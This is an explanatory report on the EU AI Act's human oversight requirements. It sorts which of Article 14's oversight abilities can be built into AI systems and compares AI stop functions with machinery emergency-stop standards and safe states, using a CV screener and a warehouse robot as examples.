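# Stop functions and other oversight requirements that can be built into AI systems

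## What oversight requirements ask for, and who must meet them

Human oversight means that people monitor a running AI system and can intervene to prevent or reduce harm. For example, a recruiter checks a program's ranking of job applicants before inviting anyone to interview, or a shift supervisor watches robots carry shelves through a warehouse and can halt them. Several countries require some form of human oversight by law. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among them, and describes their rules as less specific than the European Union's.

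Such laws require very different kinds of things. An engineer can build and test a control that halts a machine, but cannot build in an overseer's understanding of what the machine is doing, or their alertness after six uneventful months. Anyone who has to comply with such a law or enforce one therefore needs to know how much of human oversight a manufacturer can build into a system, and how much depends on who uses it, where and for what.

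The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains the fullest statutory list of oversight requirements. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It requires human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk.

### Which systems count as high-risk

*Article 6* of the Act classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second is when the system has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education or the administration of justice. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only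 a narrow procedural task, but this exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

A CV-screening system can be high-risk under Annex III. One of the European Commission's *Employment* examples is a tool that reads applications, scores them against the job description and gives recruiters the top five. It is high-risk even though recruiters can override its ranking, because the ranking is still a primary input to their decision. A tool that only finds interview slots in calendars is exempt. These examples summarise the Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which was open for comment until 23 July 2026, so they carry less weight than the Act itself. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability by the founder of a compliance firm, describes the draft more narrowly, as saying that adding a person to the process does not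 take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. The recruitment example goes further, since the tool is still high-risk when recruiters can overturn its output.

An AI vision system that spots people in the path of a shelf-carrying warehouse robot is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. The European Commission gives a similar example of a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop or a reduction in speed. Software that only plans the warehouse robot's shortest route around the building does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This refinement comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

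### Provider, deployer and overseer

The duties fall on providers and deployers, as defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. For the CV screener, the provider might be a software company and the deployer a supermarket chain that is hiring. A chain that writes its own screening tool and uses it in-house is both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use.

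The overseer is the person whom the deployer assigns to monitor the system and intervene. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that it presents a risk. Authorities have wider powers to restrict or withdraw systems. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 puts any duty on the overseer personally. If a recruiter approves every ranking without scrutiny, an inspector has to ask whether the provider supplied a tool that a recruiter could oversee, and whether the deployer chose a suitable recruiter and trained and supported them properly.

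The provider's responsibilities also continue after the sale. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe the provider as responsible for a system's design and updates from first deployment to decommissioning, a period that includes the deployer's whole cycle of setting up, using and inspecting the system.

One system may also have more than one maker, because many current assistants consist of a model and an agent program. The model is the trained network that produces outputs. The agent program is the conventional software that runs the model, holds its credentials and carries out the actions it requests. For example, an office worker might tell an assistant to let a customer know that a delivery will be late. The model writes a message and a request, in a fixed format, to email it to the customer. The request is only text, and the model has no mail account or connection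 to a mail server. The agent program reads the request, checks it against any rules its developer has set, logs in with a stored password and sends the message. If the agent program discards the request, no email is sent. An AI agent is a model and an agent program that together carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision.

The Act's definitions are similar, though they don't use the term "agent program". A company can integrate a general-purpose AI model into many different systems. Whoever integrates the model is the provider of the resulting system and has the oversight duties, even if another company trained the model. Because the provider may know little about the inner workings of a model it has bought, the European Union's amended text requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on what information, capabilities and technical access the provider needs to comply.

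### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* opens with a general duty: high-risk systems must have a design that lets people oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 4 breaks this down into five abilities. The deployer must receive the system in such a form that overseers can:

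- (a) understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
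- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Overriding an output means replacing it with one's own decision, while reversing it means undoing effects it has already had. A halted system is in a safe state when it no longer causes or threatens the harm at issue.

Under this paragraph, providers must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but they need not guarantee that every overseer does. The duty to support all five abilities applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider need not support each one to the same degree in every system. Paragraph 3 similarly requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

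Paragraph 3 also has the provider identify the oversight measures before sale. The provider builds some into the system, "when technically feasible", and leaves others for the deployer to carry out. It may use either kind or both. The robot's manufacturer might build in a stop control and write in the instructions that a trained person must be on the floor whenever the robots run. The warehouse operator then has to supply that person. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the measures the provider has indicated. On its face, paragraph 3 does not rank built-in measures above the deployer's. A provider who finds a measure awkward to build can try to turn it into an instruction. The main check on this is the requirement that the measures as a whole be commensurate with the risk.

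Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete, testable standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant, particularly when an auditor reviews it afterwards and the company explains why it was the best one possible. But such latitude is hard to avoid if one article is to cover both recruitment software and medical devices.

Article 14 is much more exact about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database. Under paragraph 5, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception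 is wide because police forces and border agencies are obvious users of such systems.

Baum and Laux call a person whose approval the process needs a "gate", and a person who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself a "switch". The two-person check is a gate, while abilities (d) and (e), overriding and stopping, are switches. If both verifiers are absent, the deployer takes no action on the match, whereas a system with an inattentive supervisor keeps running. A verifier can still approve a match without examining it. Baum and Laux add that effective oversight requires the capacity, information and authority to intervene, as well as being in a position to do so.

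### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties of providers and deployers now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use in Annex III, such as the CV screener, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through the product laws in Annex I.

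Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to later copies of the same type and model. A company that lawfully sells its first copy of a CV screener in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design in 2029 without meeting Article 14. If the system is meant for public authorities, the provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

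The oversight requirements reach the robot less directly. The Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, and only a few of the AI Act's articles, not including Article 14, apply to products under Section B. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online commentary, describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped, and the text of the Omnibus supports this. The Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The five abilities should therefore still be required for the warehouse robot, but under the Machinery Regulation and in its wording.

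### One list, two workplaces

What these abilities involve in practice depends heavily on the workplace. If the CV screener ranks women slightly below equally qualified men, for example, an overseer monitoring it cannot detect this from any single ranking. The overseer needs figures for hundreds of applications and some view of what would count as unfair. The robot's faults appear one at a time and in plain sight, such as when it brakes late for someone in dark clothing, so its overseer mainly needs to be watching. Langer and colleagues similarly say that real-time settings such as autonomous vehicles may call for sustained vigilance, while overseers in hiring and credit scoring may need training in ethical and moral reasoning.

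Article 14 singles out automation bias as a concern for systems that inform or recommend decisions, such as the CV screener. A recruiter with 400 applications and a ready-made top five has little reason to open number 60. The robot makes no recommendations, so over-reliance on it means no longer watching it because it has always stopped before. The two systems differ just as much in what their users must interpret. A score of 82 might mean that an applicant has most of the listed skills or that she resembles people the firm hired in the past, and a recruiter who confuses the two will misjudge her. Interpreting the robot correctly may only require knowing what an amber light means.

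A recruiter has days to override the ranking. She can call number 60 to interview, and can even withdraw a rejection, although by then the applicant may have taken another job. The robot adjusts its course many times a second. Baum and Laux discuss the emergency braking of an autonomous vehicle, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, so a person can influence it only by setting the sensitivity or the trigger distance beforehand. The warehouse supervisor can likewise keep the robots out of an aisle during stocktaking, but she cannot overrule individual turns, and nobody can reverse a collision.

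The comparison reverses for the stop button, which is more useful on the robot than on the CV screener. Halting the robot can remove the danger at once, provided it doesn't stop with a loaded shelf tilting over somebody. Halting the CV screener is easy, and turning it off doesn't in itself harm anyone. But the rejections it has already caused remain in applicants' inboxes, and if the recruiters have no time to read 400 applications themselves, the remaining applicants wait. A provider could give both systems a stop function that halts them when someone triggers it and overrides everything else they do. Even if both systems passed every test of that function, it would not help the applicants whom the CV screener had already wrongly rejected.

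## How to tell whether a requirement can be built in

If the CV screener is required to halt on command, an engineer can check this by testing only the software. Whether halting it prevents harm is a separate question, and many disputes about oversight come from treating the two as a single requirement.

A requirement is technically implementable if an engineer can write it as a function of the system, the provider can build it, and a tester can mark it as met or not met. An example is "Pressing the stop control ends all processing within two seconds". A requirement is context-dependent if nobody can judge whether it has been met without knowing the people, task, setting and risks of a particular use, as with "the recruiter notices when the rankings have gone wrong".

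Definitions of human oversight tend to combine tasks for people with capabilities that can be built into the system. The definition from the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), includes monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. A person does the monitoring and evaluating, but the ability to intervene depends partly on the system, because an operator cannot interrupt software that has no way to be interrupted.

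### A four-part test

The AI Act gives no method for deciding which requirements a provider can meet by building something into the system. Four questions can serve as a working test, though they come from neither the Act nor any standard.

1. **Does the requirement name a property of the system?** "The system records every ranking" does. "The recruiter is competent" names a property of a person, and "the recruiter may depart from the ranking" names a rule of the organisation.
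2. **Can an engineer specify the trigger and the result in advance?** For a stop control, the trigger is a press and the result is that movement ceases. "The system copes with anything unexpected" specifies neither.
3. **Can one party build it?** A provider can build an alarm alone. An alarm that a trained person answers within a minute also needs the deployer's staff rota.
4. **Can a tester pass or fail it without knowing the particular use?** The tester may know what kind of system it is and what its specification contains, but should not need to know the deployer's staff, premises or workload.

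A requirement is technically implementable if the answer to all four questions is yes. The answers often agree, but a requirement can fail one question and pass the others. The requirement "the robot halts whenever something is wrong" describes a property of the robot, but no engineer can list everything that might be wrong. A stop control that must also halt another manufacturer's conveyor belt has a clear trigger and result, but the robot's maker cannot build it alone. A robot that drops its load and cuts its power on command may be safe in an empty aisle and dangerous on a ramp, so a tester who does not know the site cannot judge whether it is safe.

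Some requirements can be only partly built in. Splitting them helps the provider know what to build and the deployer know what is left to do.

### Sorting the five abilities

The table applies the test to the abilities in Article 14(4), with some of them split where the wording covers several things.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Property of the system? | Trigger and result specifiable? | One party can build it? | Testable without knowing the use? | Result |
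|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand capacities and limitations | No | No | No | No | Context-dependent |
| (a) Monitor operation and detect anomalies | Partly | Known faults only | Partly | Known faults only | **Mixed** |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | No | No | No | No | Context-dependent |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Partly | Interpretation tools only | Interpretation tools only | Interpretation tools only | **Mixed** |
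| (d) Decide not to use the system | No | No | No | No | Context-dependent |
| (d) Disregard or override an output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Technically implementable |
| (d) Reverse an output | Partly | Effects inside the system only | Effects inside the system only | Effects inside the system only | **Mixed** |
| (e) Interrupt the system with a stop control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Technically implementable |
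| (e) Bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Partly | The halt, not always its safety | Partly | The halt only | **Mixed** |

Monitoring can only partly be built in, because a provider can build an alert only for a fault somebody has anticipated. The robot can sound an alarm when its braking distance exceeds a set limit, and a tester can check that it does. But Article 14 also mentions unexpected performance, and nobody can write a complete list of triggers for that.

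To help recruiters interpret an applicant's score, the provider might add a panel showing which qualifications raised it. A tester can confirm that the panel appears, but not that a hurried recruiter will read it correctly. appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight*, an engineering guide to the Act, likewise presents explanations as information that lets people interpret an output and decide whether to use it, and lists non-technical requirements separately. The panel's accuracy is also hard to establish. Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024), in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, a legal study of oversight and technical standards, note that it is uncertain how well such explanations represent the way a system reached its decision.

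Whether an overseer remains aware of automation bias depends on context, and displaying a warning doesn't ensure it. A tester can confirm that the warning appears, but a recruiter who has clicked past it 300 times may still accept every ranking.

The table separates overriding an output from deciding not to use the system, although Article 14 lists them in the same point. A provider can build a field where the recruiter enters her own ranking, and make the rest of the software use that ranking. She can decide not to use the screener only if her employer has another way to handle the applications and lets her use that instead.

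AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, divides the list differently in a non-binding guide. It groups (a) and (c) as understanding the system, and (b), (d) and (e) as autonomy over it. Putting awareness of automation bias in the same group as the stop button is a reasonable way to explain what an overseer gains, because someone who accepts every output has little autonomy. But it is less useful to a provider deciding what to build, since the provider can build a stop button but not awareness.

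Software can also enforce only part of the two-person check on biometric matches. It can withhold a match until two accounts have confirmed it, but it cannot establish that the account holders are competent or that neither copied the other.

### What a checklist can establish

Langer and colleagues expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between checklists and empirical tests of how well people oversee a system. One of their sample checklist items is that the overseer can intervene with a stop button, which an auditor can check quickly. Two other items are that the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust AI outputs and has had adequate training to understand the system's capacities and limitations.

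The checklist item on overtrust is easier to satisfy than Article 14, the law it comes from, because it covers only whether people have been told about automation bias, not whether they remain aware of it. An attendance sheet from a training course would satisfy an auditor, but it is poor evidence of how a recruiter treats rankings months later.

The stop-button item is much closer to the legal wording, but a tick beside it shows only that the button exists and, if the auditor pressed it, that it works. The supervisor may be unable to reach it in time, may not recognise when to press it, or may fear her manager's reaction if she halts the warehouse on a busy evening. Langer and colleagues see this as a general weakness of checklists, which are efficient but can let a company pass without effective oversight.

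Adding items helps only up to a point. Langer and colleagues note that the list could grow indefinitely, for instance to cover the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check, and whether signs of non-compliance should prompt a new one.

In an empirical test, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers recorded whether the overseers detected faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode bad decisions correctly. For the CV screener, researchers might give recruiters 200 rankings, plant errors in 20 of them, and count both the errors caught and the sound rankings wrongly overturned. The second count is needed because a recruiter who overturned every ranking would catch all 20 errors. Researchers could also compare designs, for example by giving two groups of recruiters different kinds of explanation.

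Such tests are expensive because they need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a reliable conclusion often takes several studies. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, and a software update or a change of staff may require a new test. Some tests also lack an agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues cite fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Anyone planting unfair rankings in the recruitment test would first have to choose a definition.

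Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist does not give sufficiently clear results. Their position paper reports no trial of either method. A checklist can also give a clear result that misses the problem. It can confirm that every recruiter attended the course on automation bias without showing whether the course worked, and under their suggestion this result would not prompt a further test. It would be safer to choose the method by the kind of requirement. A functional test is enough to show that a stop control halts the robot, but showing that supervisors will press it in time requires a test with supervisors.

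### The draft European standard

The Act leaves much of this detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following one is voluntary, but once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers.

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, comes from JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft contains requirements and guidance, is not specific to any sector, and is meant primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, that is, providers.

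Germany's standards institute, DIN, has published the draft's contents list in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). One clause covers "functional requirements" for the functions an overseer uses to intervene, with subclauses headed "Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition". Automation bias has a separate clause, with headings on awareness and testing. Training material comes under the interpretation of outputs. Other headings cover measures for the deployer to implement, the time available to react, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. For biometric identification, there are separate headings for the technical prevention of unreviewed outputs and for the competence of reviewers.

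This arrangement resembles the division in the table, since functions that an overseer triggers are in one place and the overseer's bias and training are in others. But the headings do not specify what a provider must do. "Reverse" could cover a deleted database entry or an email already sent. "Testing for automation bias" could mean an experiment with real users or an expert review of the interface, and the pass mark could be strict or lenient. The contents list is free, but DIN sells the draft itself from €105.20.

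DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. No outcome of the enquiry appears to be public yet, and the text may still change. The cover of the companion draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), carries a warning that it is not a European Standard and may change without notice.

The plan for the oversight standard has changed more than once. In December 2025, AESIA still listed a single document covering human oversight, logging and transparency. In a Serbian catalogue entry from March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), Part 3 is titled "Transparency and human oversight". By August the title was just "Human oversight".

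The work has also been slow. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, reports that Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The officials also confirmed that the Commission would assess each standard it had requested before the public comment stage. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from a Spanish engineering portal, reports that the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI systems, which covers quality management, was announced on 19 October 2026. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, offers guidance on human oversight. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the end of the draft's comment period.

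### How much to leave to standards

Even a well-written standard raises the question of who should decide what it contains. Ho-Dac and Martinez start by contrasting laws with standards. A law comes from a democratic process, binds everyone it covers and is free to read, whereas a standard comes from private negotiation among interested parties, is voluntary and usually costs money. The EU's Court of Justice has held that rules involving political choices belong to the legislature, and legal scholars count the protection of fundamental rights among those choices.

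Ho-Dac and Martinez conclude that legislation must determine whether a system needs human oversight and how demanding that oversight should be. A standard may then refine or strengthen the duty, but not weaken it. They also hold that a standard cannot balance the conflicting fundamental rights of providers, deployers and the people affected, which is a task for the legislature or the courts.

They also propose that the law define human oversight, which the Act does not do expressly. Under their definition, oversight consists of understanding the system, monitoring it and intervening in it. Halting a system without regard to any risk of serious harm to public interests would not count. A manager who switches off the CV screener to save on licence fees would therefore not be overseeing it, even though the stop function works the same way as in an emergency.

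They mainly distinguish strict duties from variable ones. A strict duty applies as written, while a variable one requires the company to work out what is proportionate in its own case. They count the stop button and the two-person biometric check as strict, and the general duty to match oversight measures to the risks as variable. They read the Act as consisting mostly of variable duties, which could weaken oversight. They accept this in a law so broad, and rely on standards to fill in the detail, including for particular sectors. Since prEN 18229-3 is not specific to any sector, sectoral detail would probably have to come from other documents.

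Proposals for the stop button include having the standard specify how a system can be halted. One suggestion is a built-in safety system that automatically interrupts operation when it detects a serious anomaly. More generally, the proposed interface would make intervention easy and effective, and the system's configuration would prevent it from ignoring a human command. Engineers can build and test much of this if the standard specifies which anomalies are serious and which commands the system must obey.

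However, some strict duties cannot be implemented technically. Ho-Dac and Martinez also class the deployer's duty to appoint competent and trained overseers as strict, but no provider can build that into a product. They suggest that a standard could set criteria for education, professional experience and aptitude. An auditor could check a recruiter's diploma against such criteria, but this check has the same weakness as the attendance sheet. The stop button requirement is not entirely strict either, because it applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

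For variable duties, they mention a method that compares how likely the system and the person are to make good and bad decisions, and weighs the benefits and harms of those decisions. Suppose the CV screener wrongly rejects 8 of every 100 suitable applicants and the recruiters wrongly reject 12. All else being equal, the method would favour leaving more decisions to the screener. If the figures were swapped, it would favour more human intervention. A standard could prescribe this procedure for a context-dependent requirement, but it couldn't supply the answer. The figures would have to come from particular recruiters and applicants, and someone would have to decide how bad each kind of error is.

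A private committee is better placed to set the time limit for a stop control than to decide how many unfair rankings an overseer may miss. If the time limit is poor, engineers can measure the delay and show what harm it could cause. The number of missed rankings to allow is a choice about fundamental rights, and engineers cannot correct it through measurement.

Outsiders have difficulty following such choices. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, quotes the Commission as saying that it cannot share JTC 21's minutes broadly with the public because of data protection and copyright. The Ombudsman also asked whether the Commission would replace deficient standards with its own "common specifications", and called for more openness on 27 November 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for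 AI*, 2026). Access to finished standards is also a problem. Ho-Dac and Martinez cite a 2024 judgment in a toy safety case, in which the Court of Justice for the first time required a standard to be published in full.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

Arguably, every requirement depends on context to some extent. Four of the nine rows in the table are mixed, and even the stop control needs a time limit that suits its use. If a robot moving at two metres per second takes half a second to respond, it travels another metre before it starts to brake, whereas the same delay would hardly matter for the CV screener.

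This shows that the content of a technical requirement often comes from its context. However, once an engineer has written "the robot begins to brake within a tenth of a second", a tester can check it with only the robot and a timer. Adding a number to "the recruiter recognises an unfair ranking" would not make it testable in this way, because the result would still depend on the recruiter. Splitting the mixed rows works because they mostly contain separate requirements of different kinds under one heading.

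Tests with users before sale are harder to classify. A provider might run the experiment with planted errors on 30 typical recruiters and show that most of them catch most of the errors. The provider has then run a test by itself, with a clear pass mark and no particular deployer in mind. The result is useful evidence about the interface. But it came from volunteers who knew they were being studied, and how well it predicts the performance of a supermarket chain's recruiters in the December rush is a matter of degree.

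A provider can make good oversight more or less likely, and can support that claim with better or worse studies, but it cannot supply the oversight itself with the product. If a robot's stop control fails, an investigator can begin with the robot and its maintenance records. If a recruiter misses a run of unfair rankings in an AI system's output, the investigator will have to visit her workplace, because the cause may be the interface, her training or the number of applications she had to read that day.

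## The stop function in machinery, and what a safe state is

Machinery has long had stop buttons like the one in Article 14, and engineers have agreed on what they must do. ISO 13850, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the general standard for emergency stops. Its third edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), says a person must be able to trigger the emergency stop with a single action, such as hitting a red button or pulling a cord, so a stop that needed a password first would not qualify.

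The emergency stop must work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, except that it must not impair other protective functions. For example, it must not disable fire suppression or prevent the release of somebody trapped in the machine. After the machine halts, start commands must have no effect until someone deliberately resets the stop, and the reset itself must not start the machine.

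ISO also requires machines to be designed so that nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing the stop button. A worker who sees a robot heading for a colleague has no time to work out whether its load will fall. The manufacturer must work this out at the design stage, possibly without having seen the building where the robot will be used, and make sure that stopping creates no additional hazards.

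An emergency stop doesn't replace guards, sensors and other safety measures. The first edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996) treats it as a backup for when those measures fail. Neither edition applies to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Article 14's proportionality qualifier may have a similar effect.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories. The robot maker's page Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* gives short definitions:

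- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

*Protective stop and emergency stop*, a manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, illustrates categories 0 and 1. In a category 0 stop, the controller cuts power in the drive units at once. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the robot and the controller cuts the power after about a second. The "safeguard stop" in Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* is an example of category 2. An external protective device, such as a sensor that detects someone approaching, triggers this stop, which halts the robot while its drives stay powered.

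ISO's 1996 edition allows only category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop, and leaves the choice to a risk assessment of the machine. Both end with the power off. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so a fault in the controller could still set the machine moving.

The choice between categories 0 and 1 can determine whether a stop is safe. Suppose the warehouse robot is carrying a free-standing shelf at two metres per second. Its braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration, so it needs one metre to stop at 2 m/s² and half a metre at 4 m/s². The shelf tips forward if the deceleration exceeds *gb*/*h*, where *g* is gravity (9.8 m/s²), *b* is the horizontal distance from the shelf's centre of mass to its front edge, and *h* is the height of that centre. With *b* at 0.5 metres and *h* at 1.5 metres, the limit is about 3.3 m/s². Braking at 4 m/s² would therefore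 stop the robot half a metre sooner, but could tip the shelf onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

In a category 1 stop, the motors can keep the deceleration below that limit. In a category 0 stop, the deceleration depends on the mechanical brakes and friction. ISO therefore says that whether a machine stops appropriately may depend on the deceleration rate, the stop category and a set shutdown sequence.

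The current standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2025) (ISO 10218-1), has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. According to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, the normal stop should not release the robot's load unintentionally, and is partly meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Workers who have no other convenient way to halt a robot for a routine break will probably use the emergency stop.

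### Five properties and their tests

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the robot standard's stop function to AI. Their guideline is an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. It requires a stop function with five properties:

1. It has priority over all other functions.
2. It shuts down all threats from the parts that the system controls.
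3. It gives people a way to control threats arising from the system.
4. It remains active until someone resets it.
5. Only an explicit confirmation can reset it.

The catalogue requires these properties only of systems with a high need for protection, which broadly means those that can injure people or damage their health. A robot moving shelves among workers would qualify, but the CV screener probably would not, even though Article 14 can require a stop function for both. A provider who lets only certain people use the stop must explain in detail how the risks justify this.

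Poretschkin and colleagues cite clause 5.5 of the robot standard, which fits the numbering of the 2011 edition. Clause 5.5.2 of that edition covered the emergency stop, according to the OPC Foundation, an industrial standards body. The 2025 edition covers the emergency stop in clause 5.4.2.

The list is easier to test when an engineer writes it as a state machine, a table of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it between them. Four states are enough. In Running, the system works normally. In Stopping, it is coming to a halt. In Stopped, it has halted and the stop is still active. In Ready, someone has reset the stop but nothing has started.

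| Current state | Stop command | Halt complete | Reset confirmed | Start command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Go to Stopping | Cannot occur | No effect | No effect |
| Stopping | No effect | Go to Stopped | No effect | No effect |
| Stopped | No effect | Cannot occur | Go to Ready | No effect |
| Ready | Go to Stopping | Cannot occur | No effect | Go to Running |

Transitions from Stopping to Running, Stopping to Ready, and Stopped to Running are forbidden. Moving from Stopped to Ready requires a person to confirm the reset, so a timer, the return of power or an output of the AI model must not cause it. ISO's 1996 edition requires every pressed button to be reset before a restart. A halted robot therefore needs two deliberate acts, a reset and a start, before it moves again. Blocking a reset during Stopping goes slightly further than either the catalogue or ISO 13850, but it prevents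 anyone from cancelling a halt halfway through.

Each property then has a test, shown here for the warehouse robot.

| Property | What the tester does | The robot passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Presses the stop in every operating mode, including during a lift and while the controller is receiving many other commands | It enters Stopping within the time limit every time |
| Shutdown of threats | Lists every controlled part that could hurt someone, and presses the stop while all of them are active | Each part reaches the halted condition in its specification |
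| Control of remaining threats | Stops the robot with a dummy pinned between it and a rack | A worker can free the dummy without restarting the robot, and the shelf stays up |
| Persistence | Sends start commands, restarts the software, cuts and restores the power, and waits overnight | It remains in Stopped |
| Explicit reset | Tries to reset the stop with a timer, a remote message and a model output, and then by hand | Only the reset by hand works, and the robot then waits for a separate start command |

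The priority test depends heavily on how the software reads the button. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, the documentation for a ready-made emergency-stop program, requires the safety controller to process the stop command in every cycle and before all other commands. If a cycle takes ten milliseconds, the controller reads a press after at most about ten milliseconds. If the software checked the button only between deliveries, the wait could be a minute, and a tester who pressed it between deliveries would not notice the problem.

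A stop that passed every factory test can fail later. People rarely use it, so a broken contact can go unnoticed until an emergency. Control Design, a trade magazine, advises periodic functional tests that follow the manufacturer's instructions.

Four of the five tests need little knowledge of the warehouse. The test for the shutdown of threats needs more, because it compares each part with a specification that somebody has to decide on. The state machine has the same gap, since it includes a "halt complete" event but doesn't define what condition the robot must be in when that event occurs.

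### Why the safe state differs from one machine to another

Poretschkin and colleagues describe a fail-safe state as one that keeps damage as low as possible, even if the system no longer does its job. In extreme cases, reaching it may mean deliberately destroying the system. A robot vacuum cleaner whose sensors fail can reach a safe state by switching off. A moving driverless vehicle with the same fault may have to slow down gradually and send warning signals, because switching off its controls at speed would leave a heavy object moving with nothing steering it. Even a controlled halt may be dangerous if the vehicle stops around a blind bend.

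The safe state can differ even between parts of one machine. When someone presses the emergency stop on a laboratory robot made by Opentrons, a brake locks the gripper's vertical axis, but the jaw motors stay on so that the gripper doesn't drop what it is holding. The heating switches off, but the fan in the air-filter module keeps running. Requiring the stop to cut all power would make this robot less safe.

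*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of the power to halt dangerous systems, treats the escalator's stop button as the simplest kind of stop. The hazard is visible, anyone nearby can press the button, and stopping usually makes riders safer. But a sudden stop can throw people off balance. For routine halts, some escalators have a "glide stop" that brings the steps to rest gently, within 60 inches (1.5 metres) on Washington's metro. A glide stop would be too slow for a rider whose clothing has caught in the steps, so the emergency button stops the escalator at once.

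Somebody still has to press the button. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without using the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

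In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The equipment may hold material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. Suppose a reaction gives off heat and a pump circulates cooling water. Cutting all the power stops the supply of fresh chemicals, but it also stops the pump, and the chemicals already in the vessel keep heating up. The pressure may rise until the vessel releases toxic or flammable gas. The operators need to close the feed first and keep the cooling on until the reaction has died down.

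As Perez explains, plants have several layers of protection for this reason. Operators respond to alarms. If a measurement crosses a set threshold, an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. The order of the shutdown steps depends on the plant's chemicals and equipment, so a general standard can require that a plant have a shutdown sequence but cannot specify the steps.

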